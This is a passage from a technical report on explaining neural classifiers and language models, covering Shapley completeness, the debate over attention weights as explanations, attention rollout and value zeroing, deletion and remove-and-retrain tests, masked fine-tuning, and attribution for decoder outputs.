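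An attribution that satisfies completeness may not show whether reducing an input will lower the output. Suppose x is an applicant's debt, and two models compute the risk scores f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x². Both models return 0 at a reference of x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. Completeness requires the only input to receive the whole difference, so its attribution at x = 1 is 1 in both models. But cutting the debt from 1 to 0.9 lowers the risk score to 0.9 in the first model and raises it to 1.17 in the second. A rule that uses only the attribution must treat the two models alike. If it predicts "cutting debt lowers the risk" with probability q, it is right about f with probability q and about g with probability 1 − q. Its average accuracy over the two models is therefore 1/2, the same as tossing a coin.

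The guarantee fails only in the worst case, and the scores could still give the right direction for a particular network. But curves like g's are not unusual. In Nair and colleagues' demonstration, the predicted risk had a roughly quadratic relationship with both average card balance and card utilisation, two of the characteristics whose direction they had left unconstrained. An applicant can rely on the direction of the effect for the six constrained characteristics, but only because of how the lender built the model, not because of the Shapley scores.

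LIME's scores are not complete in general, so the theorems do not automatically cover it, but this is not evidence that LIME does better. The theorems also leave several ways to get a sound answer. If the model is linear, its behaviour far from the input determines its behaviour nearby. For a sufficiently small change, the sign of the gradient at the input shows whether the output rises or falls; the gradient is +1 for f and −2 for g. Anyone who can run the model can also test a change directly. Bilodeau and colleagues found that once a user has defined the task, repeated runs of the model can outperform more complex attribution methods. The debt example needs only two runs, one at 1 and one at 0.9. A lender could do the same for each correction an applicant might realistically make, and state in the notice which ones would have changed the decision.

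## Attention weights as explanations of encoder classifiers

LIME and Shapley values need only a model's outputs, whereas attention weights are internal values that the network computes while making a prediction. Researchers have often displayed these weights as heatmaps over a text to show which words a classifier relied on. In 2019 a dispute began over whether attention weights can support such claims about the input.

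### Weights and the vectors they multiply

To update the vector at position i, an attention head compares a query vector for that position with a key vector for every position j, which gives each j a score. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The head then adds up the positions' value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write this as

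$$\alpha_{ij} = \underset{j}{\text{softmax}}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where d is the number of entries in a key vector and f(x) is the value vector, a learned linear transformation of the input x. Suppose a head processes the review "film was dull" and the three words score 1, 2 and 0.

| Word | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value vector | Length of the product |
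|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.24 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.24) | 0.24 |
| was | 0.67 | (0.1, 0) | (0.07, 0) | 0.07 |
| dull | 0.09 | (−4, 3) | (−0.36, 0.27) | 0.45 |

The head's output is the sum of the products, (−0.29, 0.51). "Was" has two thirds of the weight but contributes least because its value vector is very short, while "dull" contributes most despite having the smallest weight. If a negative first number moves the output layer's prediction toward a negative review, "dull" determines the label and "was" moves the prediction slightly toward a positive one.

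Something similar happens in BERT. Many of its heads put large weights on the marker that separates two passages, although earlier researchers had found that changing these weights did not affect BERT's predictions of hidden words. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 Wikipedia extracts and found that the marker's value vectors tended to be shortest where its weights were largest (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the marker contributed little. Common words also had shorter value vectors than rare ones, but attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency.

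### Different weights, same prediction

The dispute began with recurrent encoders, which are older than transformers. A recurrent network such as an LSTM processes a text one word at a time and updates a running state. When one LSTM runs forwards and another backwards, the vector hₜ at each position can carry information from any word in the text. A single attention layer then averages these vectors with weights αₜ, and an output layer computes the prediction ŷ = σ(θ · Σ αₜhₜ), where σ converts the result into a probability.

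Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. On film reviews from IMDb, the rank correlation between the weights and the effect of deleting each word averaged about 0.3, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, it was 0.05 for one class and 0.14 for the other. Correlations with gradients were also modest, at 0.37 for IMDb. Replacing the LSTM with an encoder that processed each word separately raised them to about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM mixes information from different words before the attention layer weights them.

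Comparing attention weights with the effects of deleting words tests the model-agnostic claim that the output depends most on the words with the largest weights. The comparison with gradients is harder to classify because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when computing the gradients. The gradients therefore leave out any effect a word has by changing the weights, and two networks that compute the same function could get different results.

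Jain and Wallace also expected different weights to produce different predictions. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the network put a large weight on "waste". The search found weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01. Shuffling this review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. For many texts, the search found weights that barely overlapped with the originals. Medical records of patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words in them are decisive.

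In the three-word example, weights of 0.927 on "film", 0 on "was" and 0.073 on "dull" also make the first number −0.29, so an output layer that uses only this number would give the same prediction.

These changes to the weights are interventions inside the network, and they test the model-based claim that the prediction depends on where the attention layer puts its weight. For many texts, the prediction hardly depended on this. The word "waste" may still have mattered a great deal to the prediction, because the LSTM could have copied information about it into the vectors at other positions, including the vector under "was". A heatmap labels each vector with a single word even when the vector contains information about many words.

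Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, found evidence of such spreading. They set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, into five or ten classes. In one design, the final attention layer weighted whole sentences, usually ten or fewer. In 8 to 12% of documents, zeroing the largest weight changed the decision and zeroing a random weight did not, so the weights carried some information. But in 84 to 90%, neither change affected the decision.

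Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention weight until the decision changed. Ordering them by gradient instead often required fewer removals. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order was. When they replaced the recurrent encoder of a word-level model with one that could draw on only two neighbouring words on each side, decisions changed after far fewer removals. With no encoder, decisions changed even sooner, and the attention order did about as well as the gradient order. These experiments test a model-based claim about which vectors the final layers of a particular network use, and Serrano and Smith did not extend it to the original words.

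The result of the removal test also depends on the task. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) repeated the test on LSTMs and also found that many vectors usually had to be removed before the decision changed. In question answering, however, removing the vectors with the largest weights quickly changed the decision, because they included the vectors for the words of the answer.

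A model can also behave differently when its attention weights are similar. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a decoder that was told not to use a certain word. In the hardest cases, the average share of attention on that word in the instruction was 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed.

### When the alternative has to come from a trained model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had not shown that any model would produce the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace's search chose new weights for each text separately and ignored the part of the network that normally computes them. It also had many possible weightings to choose from, since an average IMDb review has 179 tokens and the classifier reduces them to one number.

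Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the classifiers needed attention by retraining them with equal weights on every position. On IMDb the F1 score fell from 0.902 to 0.879. On two news datasets it fell by less than 0.01, and they dropped these from the later tests. If a network does just as well with equal weights, changing its learned weights is a poor test of whether they explain its predictions.

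Next they trained a second network, the adversary, to imitate the first one's predictions with different attention. For each text, training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

Here a is the adversary and b is the original network. TVD measures the difference between their predictions, KL measures the difference between their attention weights, and λ sets how strongly training rewards attention weights that differ from the original's. One set of parameters now has to produce the alternative weights for every text.

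This made the alternatives less extreme but did not eliminate them. Wiegreffe and Pinter measured the distance between two sets of weights on a scale from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights with no overlap. On IMDb, one adversary reached an average distance of 0.405 with an F1 score of 0.906, and another reached 0.615 with an F1 score of 0.905. For the same change in predictions, Jain and Wallace's search had found much more distant weights. The result may not extend beyond classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the method on question answering and on judging whether one sentence implies another, but the method failed to produce different attention weights.

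The adversary and the original network are like programs A and B, which return the same outputs by different steps. The networks' predictions are only nearly the same, but that is enough to show that attention weights depend heavily on how a network computes its function. The weights alone therefore cannot establish a model-agnostic claim. But the adversary's weights are not evidence that the original network's weights describe that network incorrectly, just as B's formula is not evidence against a correct description of A.

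Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that a second explanation does not make the first one false. Whether this answers Jain and Wallace depends on the claim being made. If the claim is that a review came out negative because the attention layer put its weight on "waste" and not elsewhere, finding other weights that give the same answer in the same network refutes it. If the claim is only that the network gave the vector at "waste" the largest weight, it is true and can be checked by reading the weights, but it does not establish that the word mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that their results should worry anyone who expects attention to provide the one faithful account of a prediction. Jain and Wallace had already acknowledged that a prediction might have several good explanations, a problem that also arises in very small networks.

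Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the weights were useful in a different model. They trained a simple classifier that processed each word without its context and averaged the results using weights from another source. The table shows its F1 scores on two medical tasks and two sets of film reviews (SST and IMDb).

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
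| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped on every task, while the adversary's usually did not. Wiegreffe and Pinter call this a "model-agnostic" kind of interpretation because a different model could use the weights. The test shows that the LSTM's weights identify words that are informative about the label, but a list of such words from a human expert might also pass. It therefore tests neither a model-agnostic nor a model-based claim about the LSTM, as this report uses those terms.

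### Highly weighted words that count against the prediction

A word can strongly influence a prediction by making it less likely. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduces a test of whether the sign of an explanation's score matches the direction of the influence. The test removes the part of the input with the largest absolute score and measures ΔC, the resulting fall in the model's confidence in its original prediction. ΔC is the comprehensiveness of a rationale containing only that part. The explanation violates faithfulness if ΔC and the part's score, w, have opposite signs. Attention weights are never negative, so they violate faithfulness whenever removing the part with the largest weight makes the model more confident in its original prediction.

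Liu and colleagues report such violations for 31% of Yelp reviews, 28% of news articles and 40% of questions about images. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be negative, cut these rates to 2%, 3% and 6%. The model predicted a negative rating for one Yelp review that contained both "good service" and "horrible garbage". Raw attention gave both phrases positive scores, although "good service" counted against the prediction. Similarly, the word with the largest weight in "film was dull" counts against the negative label.

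Raw attention did well on some other common tests despite its violations, apparently because these tests remove or keep many words at once, which hides a mistake about the top word. The text classifiers were LSTMs and convolutional networks, and Liu and colleagues used transformers only for questions about images. Raw attention had violations there too, at a rate of about 40% on LXMERT, a transformer that processes text and images together.

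The violation test mainly concerns the model-agnostic claim that the highlighted part supports the prediction. Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of removing a part. Two change the input by deleting or masking the part, and the third sets its attention weights to zero inside the network.

### Following words through a transformer

The basic version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so there are 144 sets of attention weights to choose from. By the last layer, the vector at each position has already drawn on many others. *Attention rollout*, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced, tries to trace this mixing back to the input words. It averages the heads in each layer ℓ to get a matrix of weights W, mixes this equally with the identity matrix I, and multiplies the results:

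$$R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1, \qquad A_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}W_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

The identity matrix represents the residual connection, through which each position keeps its own vector and adds the attention output to it.

For example, a two-layer classifier might read "not good" and predict from a special token at the front. In the first layer, "good" puts a weight of 0.8 on "not" and 0.2 on itself, while the other two positions attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the front token puts all its weight on "good". The last layer's weights therefore give "good" a score of 1 and "not" a score of 0. Rollout gives the front token 0.5, "good" 0.3 and "not" 0.2. The score for "not" is above 0 because "good" took in information from it in the first layer.

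Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small transformer encoder trained to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured the effect on the prediction. Across 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation with this effect was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. On a smaller version of BERT trained to classify sentiment, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout. Replacing words tests only how a model's output responds to its input, so the 0.71 correlation is evidence that rollout finds influential words in the first model, but not that information flows through that model as rollout describes.

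Some of rollout's assumptions are wrong for BERT-like models. It assumes that context and the position's own vector contribute about equally, but Kobayashi and colleagues measured the contribution of context as well below half in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021). Rollout also ignores value vectors, so "was" would keep its large share in "film was dull". And it gives the same scores for every class, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out for image classifiers, so it cannot show whether a token counts for or against a prediction.

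Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, treat rollout more narrowly, as a diagnostic of how attention mixes the inputs and explicitly not as a faithful explanation of the prediction. They trained transformers to predict people's age from metabolic measurements and found that the rows of the rollout matrix became more alike with depth, so every position drew on nearly the same mixture of inputs. They note that this convergence is not in itself evidence of learning, since multiplying averaging matrices can produce it. Rollout agreed with an approximation of SHAP on some of the top measurements, but only weakly on the full ranking.

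*Value zeroing* measures the mixing by intervening. In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), Mohebbi and colleagues set the value vector of one token j to zero, leave the attention weights unchanged, and recompute the layer's output at position i. The score is the cosine distance between the new output and the original, which measures how much they differ in direction. For the head in the three-word example, the scores are 0.004 for "was", 0.05 for "film" and 0.29 for "dull", so "dull" ranks above "was", whereas by attention weight it ranks below. In a real transformer, the outputs are compared after the whole layer, so the score also includes the effects of the residual connection, normalisation and the feed-forward network that processes each position after attention.

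Mohebbi and colleagues tested value zeroing on sentences in which one cue word determines a missing word. In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", for example, "pictures" requires "do" instead of "does". BERT chose correctly 96% of the time before further training on the task and 99% after. Raw attention gave the cue words less weight than random scores did, while value zeroing ranked them highly in every layer. Value zeroing also found the most use of the cue in roughly the same layers where a separate classifier could best recover whether the missing word was singular or plural.

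The faithfulness test used rollout to combine each method's scores across layers, then compared the results with the effect of blanking out each word. Value zeroing had a correlation of 0.26 before the further training and 0.31 after it. Attention weights combined the same way had correlations of −0.10 and −0.07, so rollout's earlier success on a small model did not carry over to BERT. Value zeroing did better than every other method tested, but 0.31 is a weak correlation. In translation models, *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) ranks raw attention about equal to value zeroing on a different test.

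A value-zeroing score for a single layer is direct evidence that a token's value vector affects a given position's output in that layer, which is a model-based claim. It does not show that the effect reaches the prediction. The blank-out test concerns the prediction, but it would give the same result for any network that computes the same function.

Recent work on encoder classifiers has begun to test plausibility and faithfulness separately. In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar encoder, to detect biased sentences in the news. To measure plausibility, they compared last-layer attention, rollout and gradient-weighted attention with the words that experts had highlighted, and no method was best for every model. To test faithfulness, they masked the biased words, restored the activations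 of selected attention heads from the original sentence, and measured how much of the difference between biased and unbiased sentences came back. The number of heads needed varied considerably between models, and model size alone did not explain the variation. This intervention identifies heads that carry information about bias, but it does not test whether any of the three heatmaps highlighted the right words. Chen and colleagues also measured the recovery with a separate classifier trained on the encoder's final vectors, which may use different information from the model's own output layer.

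## Masking words in encoder classifiers

Much of the evidence about attention weights came from deleting words and measuring how the prediction changed. Researchers check most other attributions for text classifiers in the same way, since removing a word that a classifier relies on should change its prediction. The results can be hard to interpret, because deletion leaves a gap in the sentence and the classifier's training may have included nothing similar.

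### A deletion test, step by step

Suppose a classifier gives the review "A dull film that never ends" a 0.96 probability of being negative, and an explanation gives "dull" the highest score. (The probabilities here are invented.) A tester replaces "dull" with the mask symbol, runs the classifier again and gets 0.61. This drop of 0.35 is the comprehensiveness of an explanation that names only "dull". The tester then masks each of the other five words in turn, and the probability drops by only 0.05 on average, so the explanation seems to give the right word the highest score.

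However, the fall of 0.35 may be due partly to the mask symbol itself. If the developer trained the classifier only on complete sentences, its response to the symbol is partly arbitrary. A classifier that treated the symbol simply as a missing word might return 0.90, because "never ends" is also a complaint. In that case, the loss of "dull" explains only 0.06 of the fall, and the unfamiliar input explains the other 0.29. The tester can see only the total. Comparing this fall with the falls for other words helps a little, but the effect of an unfamiliar symbol can depend on its position in the sentence.

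*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) gives an extreme case. Someone trains BERT to classify single words using a sentiment dictionary, then measures each word's importance by masking it. Every masked input is the same lone mask symbol, which never appeared in the sentiment training, so the dictionary doesn't determine the classifier's output for it. Suppose "awful" gets a 0.99 probability of being negative. Its importance is 0.09 if the classifier returns 0.90 for the mask symbol, and 0.79 if it returns 0.20.

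If masking "dull" lowers a classifier's output by 0.35, reporting that drop is a true model-agnostic claim, whatever caused it. The tester wants a different model-agnostic claim, about how much the classifier relies on "dull" when it processes ordinary reviews. Masked reviews are artificial inputs, and the classifier may process them differently from real ones. Dishonest developers can exploit such differences to fool LIME and SHAP, but in a deletion test they can mislead people without anyone intending it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore splits faithfulness into two conditions. *Agreement* requires the scores to predict the effects of a chosen set of interventions within some tolerance. Under *validity*, a word-masking test counts only if the model's training included masked text.

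### Removing and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much unfamiliar inputs can lower a classifier's accuracy. They took an image classifier with 76.68% accuracy and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. But when they trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the useful information, so most of the original drop occurred because the altered images were unfamiliar to the first network.

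ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) ranks the pixels of every training and test image by an explanation's scores, replaces a top fraction of them, such as 10%, and trains a new network from scratch on the modified images. If the explanation is good, the new network should be less accurate than one trained after random removal. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did no better than random removal. The methods that clearly did better either averaged the squares of many noisy estimates or took the variance of those estimates.

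ROAR explains one network and measures the accuracy of another. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, the result is harder to interpret. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose the original classifier relies entirely on "great", and the explanation correctly says so. A classifier retrained with "great" masked can learn to use "liked" instead, so its accuracy hardly falls and the test fails to show that the explanation was correct.

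In their version, Recursive ROAR, the tester also explains the retrained classifier, masks the words that now rank highest, and retrains again. "Liked" would then be masked in the next round. They tried four importance measures on eight datasets, using LSTMs and RoBERTa, and none was consistently the most faithful. The results depended on both the model and the task. Recursion deals with redundant words, but from the second round on, the explanations also describe a retrained network, not the original. Retraining can also leak labels, because the tester explains the correct label of each training text, and the pattern of masks can help the new classifier predict that label.

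An attribution can score well on ROAR without reflecting anything about the original network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove this with data that have two features, each 0 or 1 at random. The label always equals the first feature. One attribution ranks the first feature highest for some networks and the second highest for others, so removing the top-ranked feature destroys the label information only some of the time. A fixed ranking that always puts the first feature on top carries no information about any network, but removing that feature always leaves a retrained classifier guessing, so ROAR gives the fixed ranking a better score.

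The same thing happened in their experiments on images. Blurring a heatmap cannot add information about the network, but it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. On photographs of birds, removing half of each image as one random rectangle reduced accuracy after retraining to 28%, while removing half of the pixels at random positions left it at 71%. ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the data, which is related to but different from what a particular network relies on.

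### Training a classifier on masked text

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, keep the deletion test but change the classifier's training. Encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa suit this approach because their original training includes filling in masked words. That training isn't enough for a deletion test, because it replaced only about 12% of BERT's training text with the mask symbol, while a full deletion test masks from 0% to 100% of the input. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns an encoder into a classifier, normally uses sentences with no words masked, so the network can forget what it learned about the symbol.

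In *masked fine-tuning*, the developer leaves half the examples in each training batch unchanged. For each of the others, the developer picks a random masking rate between 0% and 100% and masks that share of the tokens, chosen at random. The developer decides when to stop training using validation data that contain one unmasked and one masked copy of every text.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar applied this to two sizes of RoBERTa, with 125 million and 355 million parameters, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. They used 16 datasets: five on whether one text implies another, four on question answering, two each on paraphrases, sentiment and medical diagnosis, and one on whether sentences are grammatical. Performance on complete texts did not drop, although training took up to about twice as many passes through the data. Training only on masked texts reduced performance and often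 failed to converge.

The next test checked whether masked inputs were now in-distribution for the classifiers. Masking every word of a review leaves only its length, so a classifier that handles masked inputs well should do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. Classifiers with masked fine-tuning reached this baseline, but those with ordinary fine-tuning fell below it.

For partly masked texts there is no such benchmark, so they used a statistical test called MaSF, originally developed for images. It compares the activations that a test text produces with those from masked validation texts:

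1. For each dimension of each layer's vectors, take the largest value across all positions in the text.
2. Find how extreme that value is compared with the same value for the validation texts. This gives a p-value, which is small if such an extreme value would be rare among familiar inputs.
3. Combine the p-values across dimensions, then across layers, and finally across all the test texts.

Combining the p-values matters because, among thousands, some will be small by chance. Simes's method, which MaSF uses across dimensions, sorts N p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the i-th by N/i and takes the minimum. For p-values of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.60, the products are 0.03, 0.30 and 0.60, so the combined p-value is 0.03, which is weaker evidence than 0.01 would be alone.

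The masks in this check followed each explanation's ranking, as in the deletion test, because strategic masking might produce stranger texts than random masking. Only masked fine-tuning consistently passed at the 5% level, with a few failures when every token was masked, for example on bAbI-2, a set of artificial stories with questions. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar attribute these failures to the test, because the validation data contained very few completely masked texts and the classifier's accuracy on such texts was normal. They also point out that such a test can detect unfamiliar inputs but can never prove that inputs are familiar. MaSF uses activations, but the claim it supports is still about inputs and outputs.

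### Scores for nine importance measures

With a classifier that passes these checks, the deletion test needs no retraining. The tester masks the top 10% of tokens, recalculates the explanation on the masked text, masks another 10%, and continues until nothing is left. If xᵢ is the share of tokens masked at step i, pᵢ the classifier's performance at that step, and bᵢ its performance when the tester masks random tokens instead, the area between the two curves is

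$$\text{ACU} = \sum_{i=0}^{I-1} \tfrac{1}{2}(x_{i+1}-x_i)\big[(b_i-p_i)+(b_{i+1}-p_{i+1})\big]$$

A positive area means the explanation finds influential tokens better than chance. The relative version, RACU, divides this area by the area for an explanation that immediately lowers performance to the level reached when all tokens are masked. Suppose accuracy under random masking is 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50 with 0%, 50% and 100% of tokens masked, and an explanation lowers the middle value to 0.60. The area is 0.10, the maximum by this standard is 0.25, and RACU is 40%.

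The nine importance measures are based on either gradients or masking. The gradient measures include the plain gradient (summarised in two ways), the input multiplied by the gradient, and Integrated Gradients. The masking measures include leave-one-out, which masks each token separately, and beam search, which builds a masking order by trying many possibilities and keeping the ten best at each step. Some measures have a signed version, which separates tokens that support the label from tokens that oppose it, and an absolute version, which ignores the direction. The table gives the area for the smaller RoBERTa, in percent. The two summaries of the plain gradient share a row because they differ by at most 0.1 here.

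| Importance measure | Film reviews (SST2) | Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | Artificial stories (bAbI-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 12.2 | 4.1 | 28.5 |
| Input × gradient, signed | −3.7 | −1.3 | 19.7 |
| Input × gradient, absolute | 7.1 | 1.7 | 27.3 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 31.8 | 9.6 | 40.3 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 13.7 | 3.0 | 29.1 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 26.3 | 40.2 |
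| Leave-one-out, absolute | 16.6 | 5.3 | 28.5 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | 21.2 | 41.1 |

Signed measures have an advantage because masking only the words that support a label leaves the words that oppose it. In "great acting, dull plot", masking "dull" can change the classifier's prediction from negative to positive. Accuracy can therefore fall below its level with every word masked, which is why beam search has a RACU of 187% on the film reviews. Even so, signed input × gradient did worse than random masking on two of the three datasets.

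Beam search and leave-one-out usually did best, but both find important words by masking them, which is also how the test evaluates the methods. Beam search directly optimises the kind of effect being tested, so a high score is close to guaranteed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a similar case, in which methods whose scores always sum to the change in output trivially pass a test of that property. The scores support the claim that masking these words changes the answer, but they are weak evidence for anything further. Beam search also took almost 21 hours on the artificial stories, compared with 39 minutes for leave-one-out, and was impractical on the four datasets with the longest texts.

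The scores were higher than those from Recursive ROAR. On the film reviews, for example, the plain gradient had a RACU of 40%, compared with 26% under Recursive ROAR. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar call the comparison imperfect because the classifiers differ and retraining leaks labels. They also could not check directly whether masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful, because they would need scores for classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning, and the test isn't valid for those.

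This approach changes the model to make a model-agnostic claim about it testable. A hospital that already uses an ordinary classifier would have to train a new one to apply the test, and even if the new one were as accurate, it might rely on different words. Training with missing words might even make it rely on more words. But if the hospital then uses the new classifier, the test results, unlike ROAR's, describe the model that makes the decisions.

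### Testing the tests

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a large classifier's prediction, so it is hard to tell which deletion test to trust. Chan and colleagues found that one test could rank an explanation first while another ranked it last. They proposed that a test should, at minimum, rate an explanation from an established method higher than one that gives every word a random score. They call the proportion of such pairs that a test ranks in this order its *diagnosticity*.

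They built 8,000 such pairs for each classifier and dataset, using LIME, gradients, Integrated Gradients and word omission. Word omission resembles leave-one-out but deletes the word. The table shows averages over three datasets. The percentages are for BERT. The cost is the number of times the test must run a classifier on each text.

| Test | Prefers the real explanation | Runs per text |
|---|---|---|
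| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 5 |
| Monotonicity: does confidence rise as more important words return? | 73.3% | 87 |
| Share of words to delete before the label changes | 67.6% | 39 |
| Correlation between each word's score and the effect of deleting it | 66.9% | 87 |
| Does deleting the top word change the label? | 8.1% | 1 |

The last test does so badly because deleting one word rarely changes the label, so both explanations usually get the same score. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which take little compute and do well for BERT and for an older type of network. Still, comprehensiveness fails to score the real explanation higher in almost a quarter of cases, so one result is weak evidence about any one explanation.

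Their standard assumes that the established methods are more faithful than random scores. They prove that if this is wrong for a share ε of pairs, the estimated diagnosticity is off by at most ε. But nobody has measured ε, and ROAR found gradients and Integrated Gradients no better than chance on images. Another problem is that word omission and comprehensiveness both delete words from the input to a classifier trained on complete sentences. If the classifier responds mainly to how strange the damaged text is, the two will agree for that reason, and the test will look good.

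### Recent tests of encoder classifiers

Researchers still use deletion tests widely. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) tests attributions for BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of BERT by removing tokens in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first. If the ranking is good, the prediction should change quickly in the first order and slowly in the second. Both orders remove the same number of tokens at each step, so the amount of missing text can't explain a difference between them. The difference could still arise because some gaps are stranger than others.

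*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) looks for explanation methods that favour certain words or positions, using BERT and the newer encoder ModernBERT. It checks faithfulness with sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but describes this check as likely to be difficult when the model does not rely on specific signals. It also swaps the usual names of the two measures, calling the effect of removing the top word "sufficiency", so readers need to check the definitions before comparing scores between papers.

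A classifier can contain clear information about the answer even when its word scores fail the deletion test. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, compared three BERT classifiers that detect dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. Two used the front token, as usual. The third added "Patient has diagnosis" and a mask symbol to the transcript, and took its answer from the words BERT predicted for the mask. It was slightly more accurate (83% against 81%). A simple separate classifier also recovered the diagnosis better from the final vector at the mask (an F1 score of 0.80) than from the front token's final vector (0.76).

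The Integrated Gradients scores for this third classifier did badly on two tests. In the first, masking the 20% of tokens scored as most supportive of a dementia diagnosis lowered the diagnosis's probability by only 0.006. The second restores masked tokens and should give a positive score if they bring the prediction back. The result was −0.035, compared with 0.081 for the transcript-only classifier. The highest-scoring words included "reach" and "cookies", which come from the picture.

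Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde suggest that the prediction may depend on interactions that can't be attributed to individual words, and warn that heavy masking may produce unfamiliar inputs. Masks in the middle of a transcript could also be especially disruptive because the mask symbol marked the place for the diagnosis during this classifier's training. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde did not test this possibility, and they used only 48 test transcripts, too few to settle the cause.

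One of the other classifiers received the same added sentence but took its answer from the front token. Its final vector at the mask also held information about the diagnosis (F1 of 0.77), although its output layer never used that vector. Finding information inside a network therefore does not show that the prediction depends on it.

### Reliance on words and the computation behind it

When an explanation passes the deletion test on a classifier trained with masks, it supports the useful model-agnostic claim that, across these texts, masking the explanation's top-ranked words hurts performance more than masking random words. This is true on average, so the ranking can still be wrong for a particular review. Passing also doesn't mean that the words are good reasons for a prediction. If a dementia classifier really did rely on "cookies", an explanation that ranked the word highly should pass.

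The test also doesn't show how the classifier uses the words. One classifier might keep a single running total, adding for praise and subtracting for complaints, while another keeps two totals and subtracts one from the other at the end. Like programs A and B, they would give the same output for every text, with or without masks, so no deletion test could distinguish them.

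## Scoring prompt words in decoder language models

A classifier gives one label for each text, so the output to explain is usually clear. A decoder's answer consists of many tokens, and the earlier ones are also inputs to the later ones. Methods built for classifiers still work at each step, because choosing the next token is a classification over the whole vocabulary. But the meaning of the scores depends on which output they explain and which words can be scored.

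### Choosing an output to explain

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that receives the prompt "Translate to French: 'The dog is black.'" and writes "Le chien est noir." One could explain the single token "noir" or the whole sentence. For a whole sentence, researchers often use the log-probability of the sequence, which *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) defines as

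$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th generated token and y₍<t₎ stands for the generated tokens before it.

In this invented example, the model gives "Le", "chien" and "est" a probability of 0.9 each and "noir" 0.8. Hiding "black" lowers the probability of "noir" to 0.02. Hiding "dog" lowers "chien" to 0.01 but leaves "noir" at 0.8, because the model still receives "Le chien est" as input. Replacing the generated "Le chien" with "La voiture" (the car) lowers "noir" to 0.05, because "voiture" is feminine and takes "noire". The table gives each fall in log-probability.

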